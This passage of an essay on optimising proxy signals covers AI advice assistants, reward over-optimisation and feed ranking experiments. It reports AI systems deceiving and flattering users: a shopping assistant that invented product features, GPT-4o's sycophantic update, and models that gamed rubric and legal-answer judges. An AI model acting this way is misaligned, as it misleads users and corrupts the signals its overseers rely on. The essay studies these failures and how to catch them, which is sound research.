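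0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

Its true expected value is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8.

An immediate rating rewards the assistant for giving the shopper false hope. Collecting the rating after the outcome avoids this, because nothing the assistant says can change whether the television meets the shopper's needs.

Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger model played the user, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two interactions. With immediate feedback, the shopping assistant learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. The simulated users' satisfaction rose during training, while the actual value of their choices fell below zero.

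The researchers then tested two shopping assistants with 200 people, 100 for each. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their chosen product met their requirements, and buyers could return it. A choice had a value of 0 if the participant bought nothing, −1 if the product was unsuitable, and between 0 and 1 if it was suitable, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

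| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the assistants. Among users of the assistant trained on those ratings, the ratings had no detectable correlation with the value of the users' choices.

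Shopping is an unusually easy case because the simulation could look up whether a television had the required feature, while nobody can look up whether a couple will be happier if they separate. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight training helps even when the simulation contains errors, because the assistant's answers can't influence those errors. That removes the reward for raising false hopes, but an assistant could still learn bad advice from a simulation that was wrong about relationships. Participants also learned the outcome within the same session, so the study didn't test judgements made days or weeks later.

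### Three longer-term signals and their costs

Some consequences only become visible over many conversations. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone whose romantic signals are ambiguous. Each time, the assistant says the other person is probably just busy. Any one of these answers might be reasonable, but after several weeks they may have kept the user from facing the situation. Anderson and colleagues propose three kinds of training signal that could detect this kind of effect.

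The easiest signal to collect is a score for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being. An answer might score well if it helps the user accept uncertainty, encourages them to consider the other person's view, or offers sympathy without endorsing their interpretation. A developer could score every conversation immediately. Most of the effort would go into research to find out whether higher scores lead to better outcomes.

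A more expensive option is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. The developer needs some real outcomes to train it, but can then reward the assistant at each turn for improving the prediction. Suppose the outcome is how clearly the user understands their situation, on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction starts at 5, rises to 6 after one answer and falls to 4 after the next, so the assistant receives +1 and then −2. If the user later reports a 7, the assistant receives the remaining 3 points. The total is

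1 − 2 + 3 = 2,

which is the real outcome minus the starting prediction. Since the assistant can't change the starting prediction, errors in the later ones don't affect which behaviour earns the most in total. This protection disappears if the developer never collects the real outcome and relies on the predictions alone.

The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out, preferring those that led to less regret or greater clarity. This uses the outcome directly, but the developer has to follow up with users over time. A rater can compare two answers to the same question, but a user can live through the results of only one, so the developer has to compare different people with different problems.

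Comparing one user's reported outcome with another's is a very noisy way to judge advice. Suppose one style of advice improves the outcome by 0.1 SD more than another. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, a random person who received the better advice will report a better outcome than a random person who received the worse advice only about 53% of the time. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 2,500 such pairs, or 5,000 follow-up answers. If 5% of users respond, the developer would have to contact 100,000 people to compare two styles.

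### Noise, privacy and paternalism

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-up data will be sparse and biased, but argue that companies already optimise for signals such as engagement, which also affect people's lives in the long run and receive less scrutiny. This is a good reason to measure later outcomes, but it doesn't show that the measurements are precise enough for training. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. That order makes sense, because evaluation requires only a reliable average for each version of the assistant, while training requires a signal that distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

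Follow-ups also raise privacy concerns. To learn from someone's regret about a breakup, a company has to connect it to what they told the assistant. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. But people who agree may differ from those who don't, so stronger privacy protection can make the results less representative. A company could reduce this conflict by asking for a short rating instead of an account of what happened, though it would learn less about what went wrong.

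The objection about paternalism is that a company would decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues want users to choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them as a coach would. They also want the assistant to explain any disagreement briefly and let users overrule it. They admit that default settings and the company's description of each option would still influence users.

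Basing the signal on users' regret or their progress towards their own goals also leaves more of the judgement to them. But this works only for harms that users eventually recognise. To protect someone who has come to believe in an imaginary conspiracy, a company has to rely on a judgement that the user rejects. The company can't use later ratings to determine when such interference is justified.

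## When optimisation changes what the signal means

The methods for choosing and weighting signals all rely on past changes to the feed, and teams made most of those changes for reasons other than raising a particular signal. Once the nightly algorithm starts searching for changes that raise one signal, it finds different kinds of changes, and past tests may be a poor guide to them. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

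Goodhart's law covers several processes that need different remedies. The optimiser may select changes that affect the signal but not the outcome, people may adapt to what the company measures, or the relation between the signal and the outcome may change over time.

### Three ways a signal can fail

Sigerson and colleagues give an example of the first process from a participant in their workshop. A company finds that past changes that raised engagement at seven days also raised it at 60 days. A team then raises the seven-day figure by sending notifications every seven days. People open the app when the notification arrives, but they have no more reason than before to keep using it. Daily data would reveal the effect of the notifications, because activity would jump on days 7, 14 and 21 and stay flat in between.

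Such tricks can be rare and still make up most of what an optimiser picks. Suppose a team could make 100 different changes. Ninety-five of them raise the signal by up to 1 point and satisfaction by half as much. The other five are tricks that raise the signal by 3 points and don't affect satisfaction. If the team has tested ten of the 100 at random, there is a 58% chance that none of those ten is a trick, in which case the signal appears to predict satisfaction perfectly. But an optimiser that picks the five changes that raise the signal most will pick all five tricks. Unlike the winner's curse, this problem isn't caused by noise, so measuring the signal more precisely doesn't help.

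*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error in the signal does damage when it favours particular behaviour, but not when it is the same for every option. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that in AI training, a signal's accuracy among the best answers matters more than its overall accuracy, because those are the answers optimisation searches for.

The second process involves people. Facebook once gave every emoji reaction, including the angry one, five times the weight of a like. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports internal evidence linking the angry reaction's weight to more misinformation and toxic content. According to leaked documents, some European political parties felt that a change to the algorithm had forced them to post more negative messages.

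Optimisation can change what a measure means even when nobody games it on purpose. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, discusses an earlier model of academic science in which labs that publish more also train more successors. Careless methods that produce papers quickly therefore spread, although no scientist in the model changes methods in response to incentives. Video makers whose style happens to score well may likewise earn more and attract imitators. Braganza's own simulation suggests that people's commitment to the shared goal can hold this process back, but that competition can still limit how far they can pursue that goal.

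An ordinary A/B test misses most of this, because both groups of users see posts from the same creators. The operator should instead look for changes in the posts on both the old and new feeds in the months after a weight changes.

The third process, drift, can happen without the optimiser exploiting the signal. Sigerson and colleagues note that an index learned from older notification tests can go out of date as notifications change. Suppose each extra weekly visit was once associated with 0.04 points more satisfaction and is now associated with only 0.02. If the relation has weakened equally on both feeds, the likely cause is drift or a change in what creators post. If it has weakened only on the new feed, the optimisation is probably producing visits that benefit users less.

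### When the signal leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) examines when continuing to optimise an incomplete measure does harm. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and limited resources force trade-offs between them, but the optimiser's target includes only some of those attributes.

Their example is a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more work to measure, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the signal.

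Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the feed starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6.4 units each of diversity and well-being. These amounts use all the resources, so the optimiser can raise the first pair only by lowering the second.

| Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Signal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
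| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If a is the level of each measured attribute and c the level of each omitted one, the limit is a² + c² = 50. A small increase in a lowers c by a/c times as much. This exchange is worthwhile while a is smaller than c, but soon becomes very bad once a is larger. When a is 7, a small further increase lowers c by about seven times as much. The last 1% increase in the signal lowers true value by 1.9 points.

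Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the signal ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the optimiser could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise the signal.

They also prove that true value eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. The first, compactness, roughly means that pushing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is too costly or too low in value. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness holds, for example, when benefits and costs simply add up across attributes, costs never become negligible, and each attribute's benefit relative to its cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

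### Does the argument survive criticism?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth thinks these conditions miss the point. Neth first objects that the theorem doesn't show that optimisation makes things worse than they were. If all four attributes in the example start at 2, true value starts at 8, and even the most extreme optimisation raises it to 14.1. The omitted attributes fall to zero, but the measured attributes gain more than that because the feed had so much unused capacity.

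Neth also objects that compactness rules out any measure of value with a lowest possible level, although optimising a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale has a lowest level, so the theorem, read strictly, doesn't apply to it.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, at least one attribute the signal omits is above its minimum. If this holds, fully optimising the signal can't produce the best result. The stronger condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than if it had never begun.

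The feed in the table meets both conditions. With well-being at zero, the best division of resources among the other three attributes gives a true value of 17.3, which is below the starting value of 18.8. But Actual Balance isn't necessary for harm. If the measured attributes had started at 1 and the omitted ones at 7, true value would have started at 16.0, below 17.3, so Actual Balance would fail. The optimiser would still have lowered true value to 14.1, because it reduces both omitted attributes to zero, not just one.

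Neth's criticism makes the conclusion less dramatic and easier to apply. The operator needs to know whether users have something the signal ignores, such as sleep, whose loss no amount of good viewing could make up for, but not whether the harm has a limit. Both versions of the argument describe where optimisation ends but not how soon the harm begins, so a company that stops early may do only good.

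### Recent measurements of over-optimisation

AI developers can watch the whole process because a training run is short and they can grade the same answers with two judges. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton charted the basic pattern. The score used for training keeps rising, while a better judge's score rises and then falls.

The pattern persists with newer methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a cheap AI judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another company also graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by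 more than 21 points from its peak.

A difference between two judges' scores proves little, because one judge may be stricter. But as Yang and colleagues argue, a constant difference in strictness can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. The stronger judge's own errors may still have changed as the answers changed.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of each gain was false. At regular checkpoints, three stronger AI models checked whether the answers really met the criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met. With a weak training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

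The stronger judge applied the criteria more accurately, but it could not supply criteria that were missing. AI judges preferred the trained model when they used the list of criteria, but preferred the original model when they assessed overall quality without the list. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. This resembles the loss of omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

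True quality can fall without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model as it trained on legal questions. Its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while its training score improved. In a larger comparison after training, 141 of 320 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The correlation between training score and accuracy stayed near zero throughout the run, so an operator who tracked it would have had a warning.

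Good results on a fixed test don't guarantee that a judge is safe to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared AI judges of creative writing. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with a larger reference judge more often than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judge that answered at once trained the better writer, according to the same reference judge.

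In one case, a writing model was trained with a reasoning judge that had 83% accuracy on the fixed test. The model's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At that point, a writing model trained with an unspecialised judge of the same size, which had 60% accuracy, was rated 542. The reference judge was itself an AI model trained on Reddit votes, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. The result therefore supports testing a signal under optimisation, but it doesn't establish that one kind of judge is better.

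### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a failure of this kind in a product with 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main training signal, which had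 kept sycophancy in check.

Changing the weights of two signals can reverse which behaviour training encourages, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer and user ratings add 1.5. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, flattery scores −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, so training discourages it. With equal weights, it scores −0.5 + 0.75 = +0.25, so training encourages it.

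Before launch, automated evaluations showed no cause for concern, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. Its A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. At least one of the pre-launch checks therefore relied on the same kind of feedback that the new training signal rewarded, and it could hardly have shown that people were approving of bad answers.

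By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to let volunteers try some models before launch. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction but didn't explain how it would measure this.

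These accounts are OpenAI's own early assessment, and they don't include an experiment that isolates the new signal's effect. But even with several kinds of test, OpenAI released the model to everyone and took two more days to recognise the problem, so a slower harm could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Weights that are harder to exploit

Some protection can come from the weights themselves. Milli and colleagues study three properties of a behaviour such as liking or sharing: how well it indicates that users value a post, how noisy its prediction is, and how hard creators find it to manipulate. They define value as what a user would think of a post on reflection. If the errors in predicting different behaviours are unrelated, the best weights for users are proportional to

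value / noise variance.

Suppose positive survey answers have a value score of 0.6 and a noise variance of 4, while likes have a value score of 0.3 and a noise variance of 1. The ratio of value score to noise variance is 0.15 for survey answers and 0.30 for likes, so likes get twice the weight although they are half as informative about value. The same trade-off between value and noise underlies proxy quality, and here it applies to ranking individual posts.

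In this model, how hard a signal is to manipulate makes no difference to users. Two creators compete for the top position, and each puts effort into a behaviour in proportion to that behaviour's weight divided by the difficulty of manipulating it. Manipulation is equally hard for both, so they make the same effort and the better post still wins. Signals that are harder to manipulate benefit only the creators, who waste less effort.

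That conclusion depends on manipulation being equally easy for every creator. Suppose a good post would score 10 and a poor one 8. If both creators add 3 points by manipulation, the good post stays ahead. But if the poor post's creator is better at clickbait and adds 5 points while the other adds 2, the poor post wins by 13 to 12. Since some creators specialise in clickbait, the operator should start from the value and noise weights and then reduce the weight of any signal that is easy to fake.

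Milli and colleagues tested the value and noise weights on data about links shared on Facebook in 2017. They re-estimated the weights each month and used them to rank the next month's links. The new weights selected links with more value to users, less misinformation and better sources than Facebook's actual weights did. But they measured value by closeness to the "love" reaction, and the creators of those links could not respond to the new weights.

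### Limits, caps and independent checks

A company can also set limits on other measures, for example by refusing any launch that reduces diversity. Different rules would have the following results for the feed in the earlier example.

| Rule | Diversity | Well-being | Final true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Keep diversity at 5 or above | 5 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Keep both at their starting levels | 6.4 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
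| Stop when true value peaks | 5 | 5 | 20.0 |

Protecting diversity alone prevents more than half of the loss, but the optimiser then reduces well-being as far as it can. Protecting both prevents all harm but also all improvement, because the feed had no spare resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that holding every omitted attribute constant makes any gain in the signal a real gain, but this requires the company to protect attributes it may not have identified.

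Limits also produce false alarms. If the company checks ten unrelated measures at the 5% level, a harmless change fails at least one check 40% of the time. Yet a change that lowers satisfaction by 0.002 SD will still pass almost any test, and 50 such changes lower it by 0.1 SD.

Another defence is to limit how far the optimiser may go. Stopping too early usually does less harm than stopping too late. In the example, stopping with the signal at 8 instead of 10 loses 0.3 points of true value, while continuing to 14 loses 4. Neth regards stopping when things get worse as a plausible remedy, but warns that the effects on true value may arrive late. Suppose each measured attribute rises by 0.25 a month. True value peaks after 8 months, and the omitted attributes reach zero after 16. At month 16, an operator with year-old readings would see the results from month 4, when true value was still rising.

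The right cap depends on how much evidence went into the signal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement in an AI model is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons between answers that the signal learned from, and K measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its original behaviour. Beyond about log M, further movement brings no more real improvement and risks doing harm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data justifies only about twice as much movement and 40% more improvement. The formula fitted their experiments well, though a plain logarithm of M did almost as well, and a large AI model supplied the preferences in place of people. The formula doesn't give a cap for a feed, but it suggests that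 collecting more survey answers is no licence to optimise much harder.

Finding the peak requires a signal that the optimiser doesn't use. Yang and colleagues used the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much as the cheap one, so they could afford only occasional checks. For the feed, the company could email a life satisfaction survey to a random sample of users. The company has to use the survey only to find the peak, because if a team keeps revising the feed until the results look good, the survey becomes a second target, and the team will also be choosing versions partly on random variation in the results.

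Yang and colleagues also tried varying the target by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any single one. Late in training, ignoring half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak hardly changed and scores still declined afterwards, so varying the target reduces the decline but doesn't remove the need for a cap.

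### Re-estimating the signal

Scheduled re-estimation is the main defence against drift, and it can also catch tricks the optimiser has already found. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining an AI model's training signal on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

In theory, updating the target can even produce steady improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is possible if the operator keeps choosing the attributes where a further gain is currently worth most relative to the resources it takes. In the example, that means raising revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, and then stopping. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its importance, and an operator who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

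The proof also assumes that the optimiser doesn't waste resources and changes little between updates, which is hard for the feed to meet. If satisfaction takes a year to respond to a change, the operator can't check the effect until the algorithm has made 365 more adjustments. Capping how far the weights may move in a year would keep the feed closer to how it was when the operator last checked the signal.

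If the operator launches only changes that raise return visits, it never finds out what happens to satisfaction when visits fall. Launching a few randomly chosen changes for some users would fill that gap. Some of these changes will make the feed slightly worse, which the operator has to accept to find out whether the signal still works.

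## Testing the signal in long experiments

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users whom a company keeps on the old system for months or years while everyone else gets the new one. Comparing the two groups shows the changes' long-term effect and whether the fast signal predicted it. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) describes such a group, which Facebook has kept since 2013. The company assigns a random 0.5% of users to see almost no ads, starting when they open their accounts. That was about 14.5 million of its 2.9 billion users in 2022.

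### Whom to hold back, and for how long

The feed's operator needs far fewer people. In the earlier illustration, with a final effect of 0.05 SD and a 26-week response, a survey after a year needs about 8,400 answers per group. If 5% of users answer, the operator has to hold back 168,000 users from the new feed. Because the new feed has plenty of users, the operator can survey four times as many people there as in the holdout. The holdout then needs only 5,250 answers, or 105,000 users. Surveying even more people on the new feed would reduce the holdout only a little further, since even unlimited answers from them would still require a holdout of 84,000 users.

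A holdout can also detect changes too small to test one at a time. Suppose the company launches ten features in a year and each eventually raises satisfaction by 0.01 SD. Detecting one of them takes 157,000 answers per group, but detecting all ten together takes only 1,570. The holdout can't show which features helped, though.

The operator should assign users afresh instead of reusing groups from an earlier test. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing whose two groups kept behaving differently for about three weeks after it ended. After a bug had given some users very bad results, the difference lasted more than three months. The operator should also draw the holdout from all accounts, not just people who open the app in a given week, and add a share of new users as they join.

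How long an experiment should run depends on how quickly the outcome responds, and even visiting habits change slowly. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, followed 2 million people who rarely visited a large platform, and only 2.3% became frequent visitors within five months. Over a ten-month period, the median time to make that change was 14 weeks. These were ordinary changes in habits, not responses to a new feed, but they suggest that a holdout of a few weeks is too short. A year is a sensible minimum, and the operator should be able to extend it to two if the effect is still growing.

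A longer experiment gives an effect time to appear, but it doesn't always make the estimate more precise. At Bing, the confidence interval for sessions per user barely narrowed over a month, because differences between users grew about as fast as the data accumulated. The operator therefore has to choose a large enough group at the start.

Besides measuring life satisfaction and the fast signals, the operator should ask users about narrower experiences such as sleep, harassment and regret, because narrow questions are more likely to show a difference. Cunningham and colleagues report that Instagram once compared users who had received recent product changes with a holdout group that had not, and found that the changes made the bullying users reported less severe but not less common. The operator could also ask about lost self-control, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute treats reports of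 it as a sign that a platform is failing its users.

The survey has to include people who have stopped using the feed. Suppose 10,000 users average 7.0 on the satisfaction scale, and the new feed drives away 500 of them who average 5.0, without changing anyone's satisfaction. The remaining users average 7.1, so a survey of active users would show a gain of 0.1 points, as large as the effect the company hopes for.

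### When the system keeps changing

While the holdout runs, the nightly algorithm keeps adjusting the feed and teams keep adding features, so the holdout measures the effect of all these changes together, including some that are only days old. If launches come at an even pace and each takes effect along the 26-week curve, only 57% of their combined final effect is visible at the end of the year.

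The operator can improve on this by moving a random group of users from the new feed to a frozen copy of its year-end version. Comparing that group with the holdout six months later shows 84% of the year's effect and excludes the effects of later launches. Starting a new holdout every January lets the operator measure each year's changes separately.

The operator also has to decide whether the old feed's ranking model should keep learning, and from whose data. If it stops learning, it gets worse at ranking new posts, and the new feed would look better for that reason alone. If it keeps learning from everyone's behaviour, the new feed partly influences it. Sigerson and colleagues warn that if the two groups' data are kept apart, the system under test may differ from the one users get after launch. A reasonable compromise for testing a signal is to retrain the prediction models for both groups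 and freeze only the weights that the nightly algorithm adjusts for that signal.

Suppose the surrogate index predicts that a year of nightly adjustment raises satisfaction by 0.05 SD, but a survey with 8,400 answers per group finds no difference. The standard error is 0.015 SD, so the result is more than three standard errors below the prediction, and the operator should stop trusting the index. If the index had predicted 0.02 SD, the same result would be 1.3 standard errors below the prediction, which is weak evidence against the index.

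### What a holdout costs

A holdout requires engineers to keep an old version running, and the people on it miss real improvements. If a company with 10 million users holds out 105,000 of them, it loses about 1% of the benefit of a year of good changes, but it gets a chance to detect whether a year's changes did harm overall.

Some held-back users also face more harm. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of a group that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. The rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher in that group. Meta says it exempts a small part of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure how well its safety work performs. The feed's operator should give everyone the protections against serious harm, even though the holdout then can't measure their effect.

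### What practitioners agree on

The August 2026 paper by Sigerson and colleagues is the best summary of industry experience with long-run effects. The project's organisers drafted a list of propositions from public evidence and their own experience, spent a day discussing and revising it with 26 experts, and refined it with them afterwards. The central problem was using seven days of data to predict how a ranking change would affect daily users after six months. The paper does not cover holdouts that measure the combined effect of many changes.

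The workshop paper records professional opinion more than it presents new data. The experts have seen many unpublished experiments, but outsiders can't check which ones shaped their views. Some of the published support is also their own work. Maria Dimakopoulou and Nathan Kallus, who contributed to the workshop paper, are two of the five people who wrote the Netflix study of 200 tests. The outcomes are mostly visits, viewing and revenue. The participants also said that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce.

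Participants thought the published literature exaggerates how common sign reversals are, because reversals make more interesting papers. Effects often change in size, though. In a Pinterest test of notification badges that ran for over a year, the gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5% but stayed positive. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, the effect kept growing during a test of more than four months.

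Kohavi and colleagues could not find any Microsoft experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. But they also advised teams to stop tests that were significantly negative after a couple of weeks, so a company that follows this advice will rarely see a negative effect become positive.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, provide the most systematic public evidence. They took 1,098 new versions from 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. For each, they used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its daily average over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual average. This is the source of the 95% agreement mentioned earlier. Relying on the predictions would never have led to launching a version that was significantly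 harmful in the full data.

The 95% seems to measure agreement only on whether a version would launch. About 79% of the 63-day results and 86.5% of the predictions were not statistically significant, so the two could have matched on "better", "worse" or "unclear" at most 92.5% of the time. Launching nothing would have matched about 90% of the launch decisions, as calculated earlier.

The two readings also overlap. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, and both readings come from the same people, so they share much of the same random variation. An early gain becomes a loss in the 63-day average only if the average loss over the remaining seven weeks is more than 29% as large as that gain. The study therefore provides little evidence about harms that take six months to appear.

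Zhang and colleagues argue that short tests are worthwhile even though they miss about a third of the good versions. A company would need to run 53% more tests to make up for the missed versions, but shortening each test from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This works if the company has enough good ideas to test and the gains add up. It works much less well for an outcome that changes as slowly as life satisfaction.

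### Why the early reading is hard to beat

Netflix's method uses an early reading of the outcome as a signal for its later value, which the industry calls an autosurrogate. Participants in the workshop agreed that more elaborate indices often do no better. One reason is that the early reading is often part of the outcome, as it was at Netflix. A company also doesn't have to estimate many weights from a few long experiments. Managers understand the early reading, but they lose trust in an index when nobody can explain why it moved. However, the participants mostly judged signals by whether they led to the same decisions as the later outcome, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect.

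An autosurrogate works only if the outcome has a meaningful early version. For example, a one-week test can't measure monthly users, and few people book a trip in any given week. Participants also expected it to work poorly for new products, radical redesigns, and revenue that a company can raise at the expense of engagement.

Bing had an extreme case of the revenue problem. A bug gave some users very poor search results, and their revenue rose by over 30% while their number of distinct queries rose by over 10%. People had to search again, and the ads looked more useful next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues explain the rise in queries by splitting the monthly total into three parts:

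queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

A worse search engine can raise the number of queries per session, because people need more attempts to find what they want. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its target, assuming that satisfied people come back more often.

For the feed, the autosurrogate is a life satisfaction survey taken early in the experiment. It measures satisfaction directly, so the operator doesn't have to assume that visits or viewing lead to it. But projecting the final effect from the early result magnifies the sampling error. The projection is also wrong for any change whose effect arrives faster or slower than usual, or fades.

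### Effects that changed direction

Participants expected reversals mainly after changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. The four best-documented cases all involve the quality of what users receive.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Fewer visits | More use after a year |
| Facebook removed most quality terms from a group's ranking | About 0.4% more items viewed after one month | Less activity after two years |
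| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than the holdout after three months |
| Bing made its results worse | More sessions per user for three days | Significantly fewer after almost two weeks |

In the first case, Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications, such as those it predicted users would rate five out of five. Visits fell at first. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) explains that the company's data scientists kept the test running for a year because they suspected happier users would eventually use the app more. The loss gradually shrank and then became a gain. A company that stopped every test with a bad start would have rejected the change.

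*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a test with 2.2 million people in which Bing deliberately gave some users an older ranking algorithm for 47 days. Most searches still had the same top results. On the first day, people made over 2% more distinct queries per session because they had to rephrase their searches. Later they came back less often. Among about 5,000 people who first met a clearly worse result after the third week, daily sessions fell by about 5% within days and at one point by as much as 20%. They also began using Bing mainly for easy searches, such as finding a well-known website.

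In all four cases, the early measure counted activity that can increase when the service gets worse. People open an app because it interrupts them, click on a sensational headline, or search again because the first attempt failed. The later measure depended on whether people had learned that the service was worth returning to. Learning this can take days for a search engine that people use constantly, and much longer for notifications.

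A better fast signal might have shown the harm from the start. In the Bing test, the share of queries that led to a click and a stay of more than 30 seconds fell immediately. So a reversal can occur even when the harm is immediate, if the company is watching a measure that the harm initially raises.

Facebook's two-year result is harder to interpret because the company kept changing its ranking during that time. The group may have missed later quality improvements as well as the original ones, so its eventual decline could partly reflect a growing difference between the two feeds.

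A small harm can stay hidden longer than a large one. Suppose a change raises activity by 0.4% immediately but also causes a loss that builds up to 0.6% along the 26-week curve. The total effect turns negative after 29 weeks. If the loss builds up to only 0.45%, this takes 57 weeks.

Early trends are often noise. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that in a 21-day test of a change that does nothing, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% confidence interval at the end of the test. As more data arrives, the running average of the measured effect moves towards zero, which looks like a trend. An operator who hopes that a disappointing feature will recover can easily mistake this trend for users getting used to the feature.

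### How people learn to ignore ads

Google's search ads team had to measure a slow effect in a system that changed constantly. People who see poor ads gradually stop paying attention to ads, which the team called ads blindness, while good ads make them more attentive. But showing more ads also changes the number of clicks immediately. This effect is often much larger than the gradual one, and it shifts with the seasons and other updates. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it practically impossible to correct for those shifts with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

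Researchers showed one group new ads and another group the old ads for months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned. This method worked, but gave no answer until the experiment ended. The researchers therefore added a third group, chosen anew each day from people who normally saw the old ads, and showed it the new ads. These people weren't used to the new ads, so comparing them with the group that had seen the new ads all along let the researchers measure learning as it happened.

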